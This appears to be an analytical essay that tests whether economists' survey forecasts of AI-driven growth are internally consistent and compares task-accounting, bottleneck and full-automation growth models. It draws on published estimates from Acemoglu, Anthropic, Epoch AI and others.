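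The flags also don't account for how wide people's forecasts are. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance and thinks growth would then be anywhere from 0% to 12%. That person can't also be nearly certain that overall growth will be between 2% and 3%. For a separate analysis of disagreement, Karger and colleagues fitted curves to each person's percentiles and found cases where the overall forecast was too narrow to be possible. They report this for 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question and year (an appendix table gives 6% to 16%). The fitted curves may have caused some of these cases.

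### Recomputing the overall forecasts

A stricter version of Flag 1 is easy to apply to the published medians. The table combines the economists' forecasts for 2030 under each scenario, weighting each by the average probability they gave that scenario.

| Outcome in 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Implied overall | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
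| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Labor productivity growth | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Participation rate | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |

The GDP growth forecasts pass the consistency check almost exactly. This matters for the tension the researchers describe, because the economists' modest overall growth forecast follows from what they expect in each scenario. Anyone who thinks the overall forecast is wrong has to dispute the scenario forecasts, especially the 3.3% and 3.5% for rapid progress.

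The forecasts for labor productivity and AI-assisted work are less consistent. The economists' overall forecast for productivity growth is 2.0%, the same as their forecast under slow progress, even though they gave slow progress less than a 40% chance. Their overall forecast for AI-assisted work is about a fifth lower than their scenario forecasts imply. In both cases the economists seem to have given too little weight to moderate and rapid progress, as if they had considered better AI only when a question described it.

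This is a reason for suspicion and not proof of error, because consistent people can produce inconsistent medians. Suppose three forecasters each think slow and fast progress are equally likely:

| Forecaster | Growth if slow | Growth if fast | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Second | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Third | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Median | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Every row is consistent, but the medians of 2% and 3% imply an overall forecast of 2.5%, while the actual median is 2%. This gap of 0.5 percentage points is slightly larger than the one for productivity.

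Skewed forecasts could have the same effect, because the weighted-average rule applies to means and the economists gave medians. As a group, their answers about AI-assisted work were certainly skewed, since the middle half of their overall forecasts ran from 8% to 20%, with a median of 10.1%. The sample is also small. The 95% interval for the median forecast is 2.0% to 2.5% for productivity and 10.0% to 18.4% for AI-assisted work, so both implied figures are within sampling error.

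The researchers could use data they already have to check whether the group's discrepancy comes from taking medians, by calculating the difference between each person's stated and implied forecasts. If most economists' overall productivity forecasts were lower than their implied forecasts, medians would be hard to accept as the explanation. If the differences were positive about as often as negative, the discrepancy would probably be a result of aggregation.

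### Growth, productivity and hours

Forecasts of different outcomes also have to be consistent with each other. GDP growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked, and hours worked depend on the number of adults, the share of them in the labor force, the share of the labor force with a job, and the length of the working week. The survey covered all of these except the number of adults and the working week. If the working week stays the same, the other forecasts together imply how fast the adult population must grow.

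The economists' overall forecasts of 2.5% for GDP and 2.0% for productivity require hours to grow by 0.5% a year. But participation falls from 62.6% to 61.0% over the five years, which by itself reduces hours by about 0.5% a year. Unemployment rises from 4% to 5%, which takes off another 0.2%. To make up the difference, the adult population has to grow by about 1.2% a year. The same calculation for each scenario gives:

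| Forecasts for 2025–2029, per year | Growth in hours required | Effect of participation | Effect of unemployment | Adult population growth required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.5% | −0.5% | −0.2% | 1.2% |
| Slow | 0.0% | −0.4% | −0.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | −0.6% | −0.2% | 0.9% |
| Rapid | 0.1% | −1.1% | −0.4% | 1.6% |

The last column should be nearly the same in every row. Everyone who will be 16 or older at the start of 2030 has already been born, so AI progress can change the number of adults by then only through migration or deaths. Yet the forecasts for rapid progress imply almost three times as much population growth as those for slow progress. This is probably because respondents raised their forecasts for both productivity and GDP when they imagined better AI, but didn't subtract enough from GDP for the people who would stop working.

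If the adult population of 270 million grew by 1.2% a year, it would gain about 17 million people within five years. Karger and colleagues note that the US population is projected to grow through 2050, but the test depends on how fast it grows. If the adult population grew by only 0.5% a year, the economists' other forecasts would imply GDP growth of 1.8%, slightly below what most official and private forecasters expect. Several economists also cited falling immigration as a drag on growth, which makes rapid growth in the adult population harder to assume.

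The problem arises because the survey's forecasts combine higher growth than official forecasters expect with lower participation. CBO expects participation to average 62.4% in 2025–2029. If it were still at that level in 2030, the required population growth would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%, which would remove much of the problem.

The calculation is approximate, partly because the productivity forecasts cover only private business outside farming, along with government enterprises, while GDP covers the whole economy. One way to allow for this is to repeat the calculation for the previous five years, when GDP grew by 2.4% a year, productivity grew by 1.9%, and participation fell from 63.3% to 62.6%. Leaving out unemployment, these figures imply population growth of 0.7% a year, compared with 1.0% for the overall forecasts, which reduces the discrepancy to about 0.3 points. The medians may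 also come from different people's forecasts. If the true median for productivity were 2.5%, the top of its 95% interval, the required population growth would fall to 0.7%.

The forecasts for the late 2040s fit together better. The median economist expected both GDP and productivity to grow by 2.5% a year, which implies no growth in hours worked. With participation falling slowly, this requires the adult population to grow by about 0.2% a year. Under rapid progress, GDP grows more slowly than productivity (3.5% against 4.0%), which is consistent with many people leaving the workforce.

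The forecasts of household income are harder to reconcile with these figures. Under rapid progress, productivity growth of 3.2% rising to 4.0% would roughly double output per hour between 2030 and 2050. The economists expected workers' share of output to fall from 52% to 45% and participation to fall too, but labor income per adult would still rise by about 60%. Yet they expected the median household's income to rise by only 15%, from $87,000 to $100,000. The gap is smaller in the overall forecasts, where labor income per adult rises by 37% and the median household's income by 11%.

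These forecasts can all be true if most of the extra pay goes to high earners, and the economists did expect inequality to rise. Smaller households, or benefits that don't count as income, could explain some of the difference. But it is at least as likely that respondents extended the line on the survey's chart of past incomes. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the historical data.

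The job forecasts have a similar weakness. In 2025, about 17% of the labor force was neither unemployed nor in the survey's white-collar, blue-collar and service categories. Most of these people worked for the government or in farming. The economists' overall forecasts for 2050 leave only about 9% for this group. There is no obvious reason why AI would halve the share of people in government and farm work, and the survey had no direct question about that share. More likely, respondents gave too much to the listed categories and left too little for the rest, as the students did when they estimated causes of death. Flag 7 could not catch this because the shares still add up to less than 100%.

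### Two answers about rapid progress

Economists in the survey forecast growth under rapid progress twice. In the main question, the median forecast was 3.3% a year to 2030. Later, before judging the effects of six policies, including job retraining and a universal basic income, economists forecast growth with none of the policies in place, and the median was 3%. The corresponding forecasts for participation were 59.3% and 60%.

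The questions differ because the main forecast includes the possibility that the government adopts some of these policies, which could explain the difference in the participation forecasts. Economists expected a basic income to lower the participation rate by two percentage points, and some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. A one-in-three chance of a basic income, with no other policy, would lower a forecast of 60% to about 59.3%.

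Policies are a poor explanation for the difference in growth. The economists expected no single policy to add more than about 0.3 points, so policies could explain the difference only if the government were almost certain to adopt the most effective ones. Rounding is more likely, since 3% is an easy number to write and the 95% interval for the main answer runs from 3.0% to 3.9%. The difference is small, but so is the effect the survey set out to measure. In answers to the main question, rapid progress raises growth to 2030 by 0.8 points above the overall forecast of 2.5%, compared with only 0.5 points in answers to the policy question.

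## Whether modest growth fits with machines that outperform people

Economists expect growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s even if AI progress is rapid. Growth at that rate would double the size of the economy in 20 years. Others expect far less or far more from AI. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI might add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years, with the research group Epoch AI, which has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions.

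These forecasts rest on different models of how machines add to output. In some of the models, AI can surpass people at most tasks while output grows by only 3% to 5% a year, but in each case only under conditions that a forecaster would have to defend.

### Adding up the cost savings

The simplest model treats AI as a way to do certain tasks more cheaply. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to the theorem, a small fall in the cost of a task raises the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) by the task's share of output multiplied by the proportional saving. If reviewing contracts accounts for 1% of output and AI makes it 30% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.3%.

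For AI as a whole, the formula is

TFP gain = (share of tasks exposed to AI) × (share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate) × (average saving on labor costs) × (labor's share of output).

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the numbers Acemoglu put into this formula in 2024 with those Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used that year.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
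|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of output, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu's inputs give 0.07 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel's give 0.68. Aghion and Bunel are somewhat more optimistic about each input, and because the formula multiplies the inputs, their estimate is about ten times as high.

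Karger and colleagues attribute a range of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to Aghion and Bunel. With their other inputs unchanged, the formula gives 1.3 only if about 95% of exposed tasks are profitable to automate, instead of 50%. Acemoglu used a much lower figure, 23%, because he thought the cost of putting AI to work might exceed the benefit for the remaining exposed tasks, according to MIT Sloan.

Both estimates concern AI of limited ability over one decade, but the formula can also be applied to much stronger machines. Suppose that within 20 years machines do everything people now do, at half the cost, and that everyone uses them. Labor's share of output is about 60%. Economists measure large savings in logarithms, so halving a cost counts as a saving of 0.69. The total gain is 0.6 × 0.69, or about 0.42, which over 20 years is 2.1 percentage points a year. An economy that would have grown by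 2% a year without AI would therefore grow by about 4%.

So task accounting allows machines that outperform people at everything to coexist with 4% growth, provided they cost only about half as much as people and take two decades to spread. But the formula is accurate only for small changes, and these are much larger. It also leaves out the investment that cheap machines attract. Even for Acemoglu's small productivity gain of 0.7%, MIT Sloan gives a GDP gain of 1.1% to 1.8%, and the effect of investment can be far larger when machines replace most workers.

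### Bottlenecks

If AI made half of all tasks almost free, people would do more of them but still need the other half, and spending would shift toward that other half. How far it shifts depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily an economy can use more of one task in place of another. With σ at 0.5, a 10% fall in a task's relative price raises its relative use by only about 5%, so its share of spending falls. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and often call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

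Let s be the share of tasks, by value, that machines take over, and let x be the factor by which machines raise the output of those tasks. If σ is 0.5 and the number of people working on each remaining task stays the same, output as a multiple of its starting level is

Y = 1 / (s/x + (1 − s)).

A traveler who covers half of a journey instantly still spends half the original time on the rest, so the average speed only doubles. Similarly, making half of all tasks limitlessly productive only doubles output, which is growth of 3.5% a year over 20 years. A tenfold improvement in those tasks already raises output by 82%, so a thousandfold improvement would add little more.

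The result changes if workers can move. When everyone who used to do the automated half joins the other half, twice as many people do the remaining tasks and output quadruples. That is 7.2% a year over 20 years. For limitlessly productive machines and any σ below 1, the formulas are

labor stays put: Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

labor moves: Y = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The table gives the results, with the growth rate over 20 years in brackets.

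| Elasticity | Share of tasks automated | Labor stays put | Labor moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 1.2 times (0.9%) | 2.4 times (4.4%) |
| 0.2 | 90% | 1.8 times (2.9%) | 18 times (15.5%) |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 times (3.5%) | 4 times (7.2%) |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10 times (12.2%) | 100 times (25.9%) |
| 0.8 | 50% | 16 times (14.9%) | 32 times (18.9%) |

With an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no bottleneck. If even one small task became limitlessly productive, output would become limitless too, because people could always substitute that task for something else.

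The last few tasks to be automated have a large effect on output. With an elasticity of 0.5, and if workers don't move to the remaining tasks, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. AI researchers gave similar dates for machines that do "over 90%" of tasks and machines that do "every task", but the two milestones have very different economic consequences.

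With growth of 3% to 5% a year over 20 years and an elasticity of 0.5, machines could become limitlessly productive at 45% to 62% of tasks if labor stays put, but at only 26% to 39% if it moves. Modest growth is therefore barely compatible with this happening at "most tasks", and only if displaced workers largely cannot move to other tasks. At an elasticity of 0.2, the range is much higher, at 91% to 98% if labor stays put.

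Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustration by the growth economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula for labor that does not move gives the same figure when the elasticity is 0.2. If the displaced workers did move, the same elasticity would raise GDP by 138%. Few accountants will retrain as electricians within a year or two, but over 20 years many workers retire and young people choose other trades, so the lower figure seems to fit a sudden change better than a gradual one.

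There is little evidence on the elasticity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses 0.5, which traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates it cites range from below 1 to above 1. A forecast that relies on bottlenecks therefore uses a number that nobody has measured well, and the table shows how much the forecast depends on it.

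All of these growth rates leave out other sources of growth. Adding the usual 2% a year would raise 3.5% to about 5.6%. But *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that past TFP growth came largely from improvements in machines, so adding the full 2% would count some of the gains twice.

Machines can also outperform people without being limitlessly productive. If they halve the cost of 80% of tasks, and σ is 0.5, output rises by about 70% whether or not labor moves, or 2.7% a year over 20 years. This is probably the easiest way to reconcile very capable AI with modest growth, but it assumes that nobody builds more machines in response. Suppose instead that labor did every task beforehand, and that investors kept adding machines until each earned 11.5% of its price a year, enough to cover wear and an ordinary return. Output would eventually be about eleven times as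 high. But the machines would cost roughly 50 years' worth of today's output, so the economy would take decades to reach that level.

### Machines that can do everything

A bottleneck requires something that machines can't do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows that the Baumol effect can keep growth steady even when automation is nearly complete, with well under 100% of income going to the owners of capital. If automation becomes complete, that argument no longer applies.

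In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less than the last because there are fewer people to run it. If machines can replace people entirely, investors can build the workers as well as the factories, and doubling both doubles output. Growth is then

(share of output invested) × (output per dollar of capital) − (share of capital that wears out each year).

Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Korinek and colleagues assume a capital stock worth 3.5 years of output, so each dollar of capital produces about 29 cents a year. At that ratio, a fully automated economy would grow by only 2.1% a year. To grow by 5%, it would need each dollar of capital to produce 40 cents a year, and to grow by 30%, it would need $1.40.

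Even with complete automation, growth could stay modest for some time if the machines that replace people are only slightly cheaper than the people. Besides full automation, explosive growth requires machines that earn back their cost quickly, or a much larger share of output going into investment. Anyone who forecasts both full automation and 3% growth is implicitly forecasting expensive machines, and has to explain why they would stay expensive when the price of computing has fallen for decades.

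Automated research could make machines cheaper. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the stock of useful ideas by about 0.35%. As long as people do the research, the number of people limits progress. But if machines do it, better ideas raise output per dollar of capital, so the economy grows faster and can pay for more machine researchers. They produce more ideas, and the growth rate keeps rising.

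Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit. In a Type II explosion, it rises so fast that output becomes infinite at a definite date. Infinite output is impossible, so the model must fail before then. They also find standard models in which AI raises the growth rate once and permanently, and others in which it lowers growth.

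Most writers use "explosive growth" to mean growth of about 30% a year. In a report for the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson points out that the world economy would then double every two to three years, instead of every 20 to 30. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) name three possible drivers of such growth: AI workers whose numbers can grow along with capital, a rapid increase in those numbers, and a large jump in output if automation happens quickly. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

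Erdil and Besiroglu are two of the best-known defenders of the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. Yet they give such growth only about even odds by 2100 if AI that can broadly substitute for human labor is developed, according to Karger and colleagues. A forecaster who expects very capable AI but no explosive growth therefore doesn't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu, though one who is certain there will be no explosive growth does.

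The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the models depend on conditions that must hold exactly. For example, endless fast growth in the formula above requires that returns to capital do not diminish at all. This is a good objection to infinite output, but a weaker one to a few decades of very fast growth. If a 1% increase in capital raised output by only 0.95%, each dollar of capital would still produce about 71% as much after capital had grown a thousandfold.

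Bottlenecks in research are a more serious obstacle to explosive growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that the same kind of bottleneck that keeps growth steady when AI automates the production of goods can also prevent an explosion when AI automates research. A machine might design a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but each still needs a trial that takes years. If research depends on slow physical steps, the feedback loop between ideas and output is weaker.

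In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu notes that countries catching up with richer ones have achieved double-digit growth many times. This shows that an economy can build and reorganize that quickly. But those countries could copy existing techniques, whereas an economy at the frontier has to invent them.

Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that growth can exceed 20% a year in Epoch's own model once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This is compatible with the bottleneck arithmetic if automation is fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and labor that moves to the remaining tasks, making 30% of tasks limitlessly productive doubles output. That amounts to growth of 3.6% a year if it takes 20 years, and almost 20% a year if it takes four. Much of the disagreement about growth rates is therefore about how many years automation will take.

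### How long adoption takes

History suggests that a new technology takes many years to transform an economy. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) gives the example of the industrial revolution that began around 1870. It says that electricity and mass consumption had created an entirely different world fifty years later, apparently without extreme growth rates in the years between. The usual explanation is that factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

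Computers followed a similar path. IBM's first personal computer went on sale in 1981, but the strongest gains came much later. Chief Investment Officer's *GDP Growth Will Limp Along for the Next 10 Years* reports that from 1997 to 2000, labor productivity grew by an average of 3% a year and GDP by 4.5%. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, reports that US labor productivity grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6% a year since. So computers lifted productivity growth about 0.7 points above its postwar average for a few years, and then it fell below that average.

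These cases show that a technology can transform daily life while GDP grows by less than 5% a year. They are better evidence about the speed of adoption than about the size of the eventual effect, because neither electric motors nor computers could do most of what people do at work.

A lag also delays growth without removing it. If AI is to double output within 15 years and growth stays at 2% for the first five, growth has to average 6.1% over the remaining ten. Someone who explains a low growth forecast by slow adoption should therefore expect higher growth later, unless adoption takes so long that the gains are too spread out to raise growth much. Doubling output over 30 years requires average growth of only 2.3% a year.

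It is uncertain whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* argues that AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the obstacles people expected don't seem to exist in practice. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds that adoption is growing rapidly, but reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Signing up for a chatbot takes minutes, but output rises when organizations rebuild their procedures around one, which may take a hospital years.

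### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which run to 2030, separate AI's capability from its adoption. Each scenario specifies what share of the economy's tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it saves each time.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
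| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving per use | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

The gains are relative to an economy without AI, which would grow by 2% a year. GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because machines take over work and investors build more of them, an effect that simple task accounting misses.

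Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes a substantial scenario in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own. The resulting 8.3% gain adds about 1.3 points a year over the six years from 2024, bringing total growth to about 3.3% a year. The scenario combines impressive capability with modest growth in a fully specified model. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030.

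Adoption accounts for much of that difference. If AI had the abilities and savings of the extreme scenario but people used it only as often as in the modest one, the accounting formula would give a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 4.8%. At the extreme scenario's rate of use, the gain would be 14.4%.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment in 2030 is 4.6% in the substantial scenario and nearly 12% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34% higher because those jobs are the bottleneck. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

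Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so they are not forecasts. But they did ask 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities, use and effects on work. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. This is a promising way to get coherent forecasts of AI and the economy, since the model calculates the economic effect from what people believe about AI. However, the respondents did not have to forecast GDP themselves, and the model's result may not match what they expect for the economy.

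The model leaves out robots and the possibility that lost wages reduce demand. It also gives automated research a very small effect. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas in 2030 by only 0.6%, partly because research gains take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues call their estimates of these research effects a likely lower bound.

### The case against double-digit growth

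In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue against forecasts of much faster growth, such as the 10% to 15% a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They also think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, so they hold both of the views whose consistency is in question.

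They advise people to think about levels before growth rates. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, which already sounds like a lot. Growth of 16.6% would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on casual claims of rapid growth. But it does not show that a tenfold increase is impossible, and intuitions about levels come from a world in which people do most of the work.

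Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in a textbook model. In their view it requires five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively.

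The first of these is about adoption and the second about bottlenecks. The fifth does not seem necessary for a short burst of growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year with almost no contribution from automated research, because AI takes over a lot of work within a few years. Automated research matters more for sustaining such growth.

The five assumptions are also not independent. If automation is fast and universal, AI probably does a lot of research too. So if each assumption had a 60% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be considerably higher than the 8% that independence would imply.

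The third assumption reflects an old worry that people who lose their wages can't buy what the machines make. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas looked for this possibility in the economics papers behind the main growth forecasts and did not find it; all the forecasts he reviewed were positive. The income from automated production has to go to someone, so demand falls short only if the owners of the machines neither spend nor invest it. That could happen in a panic or a slump, but it seems less likely to last for 15 years.

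The strongest counterarguments to Moll and Imas predate their essay. Epoch AI's model gave growth of 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, even with frictions such as limits on how quickly people can invest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to the weight that economists give to bottlenecks. If that is right, more evidence about AI's abilities will not settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about how much the remaining human work will hold back the rest of the economy.

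Moll has also bet on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and a partner stake $240,000 against $60,000 that US output per person will not grow by 15% or more within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, their side of the bet is favorable to anyone who puts the chance of such growth below 20%, so the bet is weaker evidence of his confidence than the words "extremely unlikely."

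### What the 2026 data can show

The economic data for 2026 isn't yet enough to distinguish between these models. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the economic paths diverge almost entirely after 2027, so even an economy on the extreme path would look fairly ordinary now. They point out that the small effects so far are consistent both with AI's impact staying small and with the very beginning of an upheaval.

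GDP growth is an especially poor guide because it includes spending on building AI. IANS's *AI boom gives global growth lift* reports that in September the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described AI's near-term contribution to growth as a "positive demand shock" from investment. Strong growth in a year of heavy spending on data centers shows that companies expect AI to pay off, not that AI has made other businesses more productive.

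The errors can also make AI's contribution look too small. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that companies often record the cost of training models as a current expense rather than an investment, which leaves part of what they have built out of GDP. In the IMF's view, GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution while understating its wider effect on productivity.

Productivity figures are closer to what the models predict, but they don't show what caused a change. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that AI's effects on US productivity and employment have been small so far. Productivity growth has picked up recently, but they attribute this mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Faster productivity growth in industries that use AI heavily but do not build it would be stronger evidence of AI's effect.

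A decline in labor's share of income would also be ambiguous. It may be a sign that machines are displacing workers, but it is a poor measure of how much they have raised productivity. When a machine takes over a task, the wages for that task become income for the machine's owner, however little money the machine saves. If machines took over 5% of the work people do, with tiny savings and no new tasks for people, labor's share would fall from 60% to about 57%. In Korinek and colleagues' model, output would rise by about 4% to 5% once investors had built the extra machines, but TFP would hardly change. Larger savings would raise output more and restore part of labor's lost share, because spending would shift toward the work people still do. Labor's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher profits in industries with little competition.

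### Which forecasts can go together

The models allow the following combinations. The growth rates in the rows about bottlenecks and full automation leave out other sources of growth.

| Model | Forecast of AI's abilities and use | Growth it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Task accounting | Limited AI, profitable for 5% to 30% of tasks over ten years | 2% to 3% |
| Task accounting | Machines do all human work at half the cost, spreading over 20 years | About 4%, before extra investment |
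| Bottlenecks, elasticity 0.5 | Machines become limitlessly productive at half of tasks over 20 years | 3.5% if labor stays put, 7.2% if it moves |
| Bottlenecks, elasticity 0.5 | The same for 90% of tasks | 12% to 26% |
| Bottlenecks, elasticity 0.2 | The same for 90% of tasks | 3% if labor stays put, 15% if it moves |
| Full automation | Machines do everything but remain expensive | 2% to 5% |
| Full automation with automated research | Machines do everything cheaply and keep improving | 30% or more |

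Growth can stay near 2% with any of these abilities for as long as few people use them. But none of the models allows decades of 3% to 5% growth in an economy that widely uses machines to do every task far more cheaply than people and leaves investors free to build more of them. A forecaster who expects that combination has to name a further obstacle, such as a law that limits the machines or a shortage of energy or land.

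The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth under rapid progress is easier to defend, because in their scenario AI surpasses people at most work, though not all. But slow adoption can hardly explain such low growth in the late 2040s, and by then displaced workers would have had many years to move to other work. Growth would stay that low only if the remaining human work were very hard to replace, or if the machines were not much cheaper than the people they could replace.

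## Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

Economic models allow such a wide range of growth rates that two people can expect the same AI capabilities and still disagree about how much AI will affect growth. They may also disagree because they expect different capabilities. New evidence about what AI can do should bring their growth forecasts together, and a person's capability forecast should be a good guide to their growth forecast, only if the disagreement is mainly about capabilities rather than economics.

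*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) concludes that people mostly disagree about AI, but Karger and colleagues conclude from their 2026 survey that people mostly disagree about economics.

### Cunningham's collection of forecasts

Cunningham gathered 14 published estimates, dated from March 2023 to September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. They come from academics such as Daron Acemoglu, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, from institutions such as Goldman Sachs, the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and from Epoch AI. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek wrote another. For 12 of the estimates, Cunningham also listed the main assumptions. Seven of these show the range:

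| Estimate | Added growth per year (percentage points) | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | Profitable for 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | Affects about 10% of GDP, rising to perhaps 15% in two decades |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | Saves 30% of costs on the tasks it helps with |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | Could replace up to a quarter of current work, without robots |
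| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 30 | Automates most tasks within two decades as computing power grows |

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's view that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham uses "economics" to mean AI's current economic impact, the speed of adoption, and how easily AI's services can replace human ones.

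The best evidence for this view is that Korinek helped write both the 2.8-point estimate and the 18-point one, which appeared ten months apart. He presumably did not change his mind about how economies work in that time, but the later paper considers machines that can do everything. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its explanation of the range with which jobs AI can automate, and contrasts Acemoglu with Korinek.

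But some of these numbers are not anyone's forecast. Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from one of their scenarios, and in another, full automation takes only five years. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, does not personally predict 30% growth in the US over the next ten years. If one person calculates the effects of limited AI and another calculates the effects of unlimited AI, their different results don't show that they disagree.

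The other 12 estimates are all at or below 2.8 points, and economic assumptions matter more among them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's, although both use the same formula. On a log scale, which makes the contributions add up, 47% of the gap comes from the share of tasks exposed to AI, 33% from the share of those tasks that are profitable to automate, 17% from the savings per task and 3% from labor's share of output. Exposure is mainly about AI, but profitability is at least partly about adoption. An IMF estimate for Europe uses almost the same exposure, adoption and savings as Acemoglu's, yet puts the gain at 0.2 points a year, nearly three times as much, partly because it assumes the gains arrive in five years instead of ten.

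### How the survey separates the two kinds of disagreement

Karger and colleagues asked each respondent to estimate the odds of rapid AI progress and to forecast economic growth with and without it, so they could measure disagreement about AI and disagreement about its economic effects. They used the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles that respondents gave for the outcome overall and under rapid progress.

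They first fitted a curve to each set of percentiles. For GDP growth they used a normal distribution, and for percentages such as labor force participation a beta distribution, which stays between fixed limits. People had not given 10th and 90th percentiles for slow and moderate progress, so the researchers combined these into a single "not rapid" scenario and worked out its mean and variance from the rest. The mean follows from the mixture rule, under which the overall mean is a weighted average of the scenario means. If p is the chance of rapid progress, the variances must satisfy

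overall variance = p × (rapid variance) + (1 − p) × (other variance) + p(1 − p) × (rapid mean − other mean)².

They then pooled everyone's curves and split the total variance into four parts by applying the law of total variance to scenarios and then to forecasters. Under this law, the variance of a mixed population is the average variance within its groups plus the variance of the groups' averages.

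An example from the paper's appendix shows how this works. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% ± 0.9 | 2% ± 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

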